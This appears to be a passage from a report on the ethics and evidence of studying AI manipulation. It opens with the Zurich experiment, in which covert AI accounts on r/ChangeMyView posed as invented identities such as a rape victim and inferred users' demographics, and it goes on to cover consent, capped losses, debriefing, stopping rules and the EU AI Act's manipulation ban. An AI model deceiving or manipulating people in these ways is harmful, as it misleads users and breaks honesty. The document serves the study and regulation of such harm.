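Between November 2024 and March 2025, the University of Zurich researchers ran their secret AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal, professional or social identity. The identities included a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another AI model searched users' posting histories to infer their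 age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules. The forum's moderators heard about the experiment only after it ended. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

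The researchers argued that the subject was important, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The last argument is a serious one because people who know about an influence may respond to it differently. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which US rules allow research without informed consent. The risk must be minimal, participants' rights and welfare must not suffer, the study must be impracticable with informed consent, and researchers should inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

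The Reddit experiment would have had difficulty meeting them. Telling people about invented experiences of rape to change their minds is hard to reconcile with respecting their rights. Researchers can also practicably study covert influence with participants' consent. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, and few of them noticed the covert arguments that followed. Very few of the voters they invited enrolled, so requiring consent can make a study less representative, but the study was still possible.

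A study could ask people to consent in advance to an assistant that may sometimes mislead them, without telling them when or how. The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) similarly warned participants that some information might be inaccurate. The warning should be broad enough to hide the tactic but specific enough for people to decide whether to refuse. For example, "You may see persuasive content" may be too vague to cover a lie about money.

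Sen and colleagues compare such research with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Those trials use the lowest dose that works and monitor people closely. The equivalent in a manipulation study is a cap on losses. Researchers could give each participant £50 to spend, block all other payments and refund everyone at the end. But people may resist a £5,000 mistake more than a £50 one, so multiplying a small measured loss by 100 would not give a reliable estimate of severe harm.

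Debriefing has to correct false beliefs as well as reveal the deception. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and written instructions, and used a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. Researchers cannot reach everyone who reads a false story on a public forum, so bystanders can be left misled, which is another objection to the Reddit experiment.

A long study also needs an independent board with the power to end it under a written stopping rule, such as ending the trial if average losses in the manipulative group exceed those in the honest group by £10. If the board checks the results repeatedly, it should require stronger statistical evidence at each early check, because every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Researchers can also monitor individual conversations, as Velez and colleagues did with a system that alerted them immediately to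 unsafe ones so that they could respond.

Trials run by providers also need independent checks. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so others can apply the method elsewhere, but outsiders can't check the Claude.ai figures without access to the conversations. Independent researchers should be able to inspect the assignment records, the complete list of outcomes and a protected sample of conversations. They also need the right to publish results that are unfavorable to the company, which could otherwise release only the trials that found no harm.

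### What evidence EU rules call for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. An amendment in July 2026 left that ban essentially unchanged, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. The amendment added bans on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

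For that ban to apply to a deployed assistant, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* require all three further conditions to be met, with a "plausible causal link" between them. Each condition requires different evidence.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Most useful evidence | What a vignette can add |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Transcripts and audits of the product | Whether people regard the technique as manipulative |
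| The technique is meant to, or does, impair informed choice and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | A randomised comparison with and without the technique | A hint about the direction of the effect |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Records of losses, health or other later outcomes | Almost nothing |

The legal standard is in some ways easier to meet than the scientific one. Authorities can show a plausible causal link without a randomised trial, and the words "reasonably likely" mean that they don't have to wait for the harm to occur. According to a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they also don't have to prove that a person intended to deceive anyone.

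The threshold of harm is more demanding. According to the law firm Freshfields, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but Article 5 gives no figure. A £50 loss seems unlikely to qualify on its own, whereas the loss of someone's savings probably would. Because the article also mentions harm to a "group of persons", a regulator could argue that many small losses add up, though that argument is uncertain because the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU consumer law still applies to conduct below the harm threshold, and may be a better fit for the £30,000 example.

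A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. A study meant to inform this rule should therefore record participants' age, disability and debt or poverty, rather than rely only on personality scores.

Akbulut and colleagues report that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Counting manipulative phrases would not be enough under that definition. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should measure process harm as well, because the model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe at that stage.

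The Act's rules on testing could make it harder to run studies that deceive participants. For "testing in real-world conditions", it defines informed consent as agreement after learning of all aspects relevant to the decision to take part, and a participant could reasonably consider a planned deception relevant. The definition concerns tests of whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so it may not cover independent research on a product already on sale, but researchers should find out whether it does before recruiting anyone.

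### A sequence of studies

The cheapest useful evidence should come first, and each stage should determine whether the next is worth running.

1. Audit the deployed product to find out which behaviours occur, how many different users encounter them and in what circumstances. People should check a random sample of the conversations that the classifier marked as harmless, as well as those it flagged.
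2. Use vignettes to learn which of these behaviours people consider manipulative, and to help choose some for testing. Include a few that the vignettes suggest are harmless.
3. Run a live experiment with consenting adults, capped losses and a full debriefing. If a behaviour changes real choices, test it for several weeks with people who have their own reasons for using the assistant.
4. Have the provider withhold the behaviour from a random half of the users who would otherwise encounter it, with independent researchers overseeing the trial. Measure purchases, refunds, complaints and regret for at least several months.
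5. Combine the exposure rate, effect and losses in the harm formula, and give a range that reflects the uncertainty in all of them. Repeat the audit after each major update, and use case-control studies to look for rare severe harm throughout.

If the audit finds a plainly deceptive behaviour, such as a false deadline, the provider should remove it immediately, without first running a trial. The later studies are for behaviours whose effects are uncertain, such as warmth or praise, and for estimating harm that has already happened.

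### A checklist for judging a harm claim

- What would the assistant have done otherwise? A comparison with an honest assistant answers a different question from a comparison with no assistant.
- Does the exposure rate count users or conversations, and does it come from the product people actually use, with a date and version?
- Did researchers randomly assign the behaviour, or did they compare people who happened to encounter it with people who didn't?
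- Is the outcome a real loss, after refunds and benefits, or only a purchase, a changed opinion or a stated intention?
- How many people left each group before the end, and could harmed users have been more likely to leave?
- If the study found no harm, how large an effect could it have missed?
- Does the average conceal a small group with large losses, and did the researchers choose that group before seeing the data?
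- Who controlled the data, and could independent researchers have published an unwelcome result?
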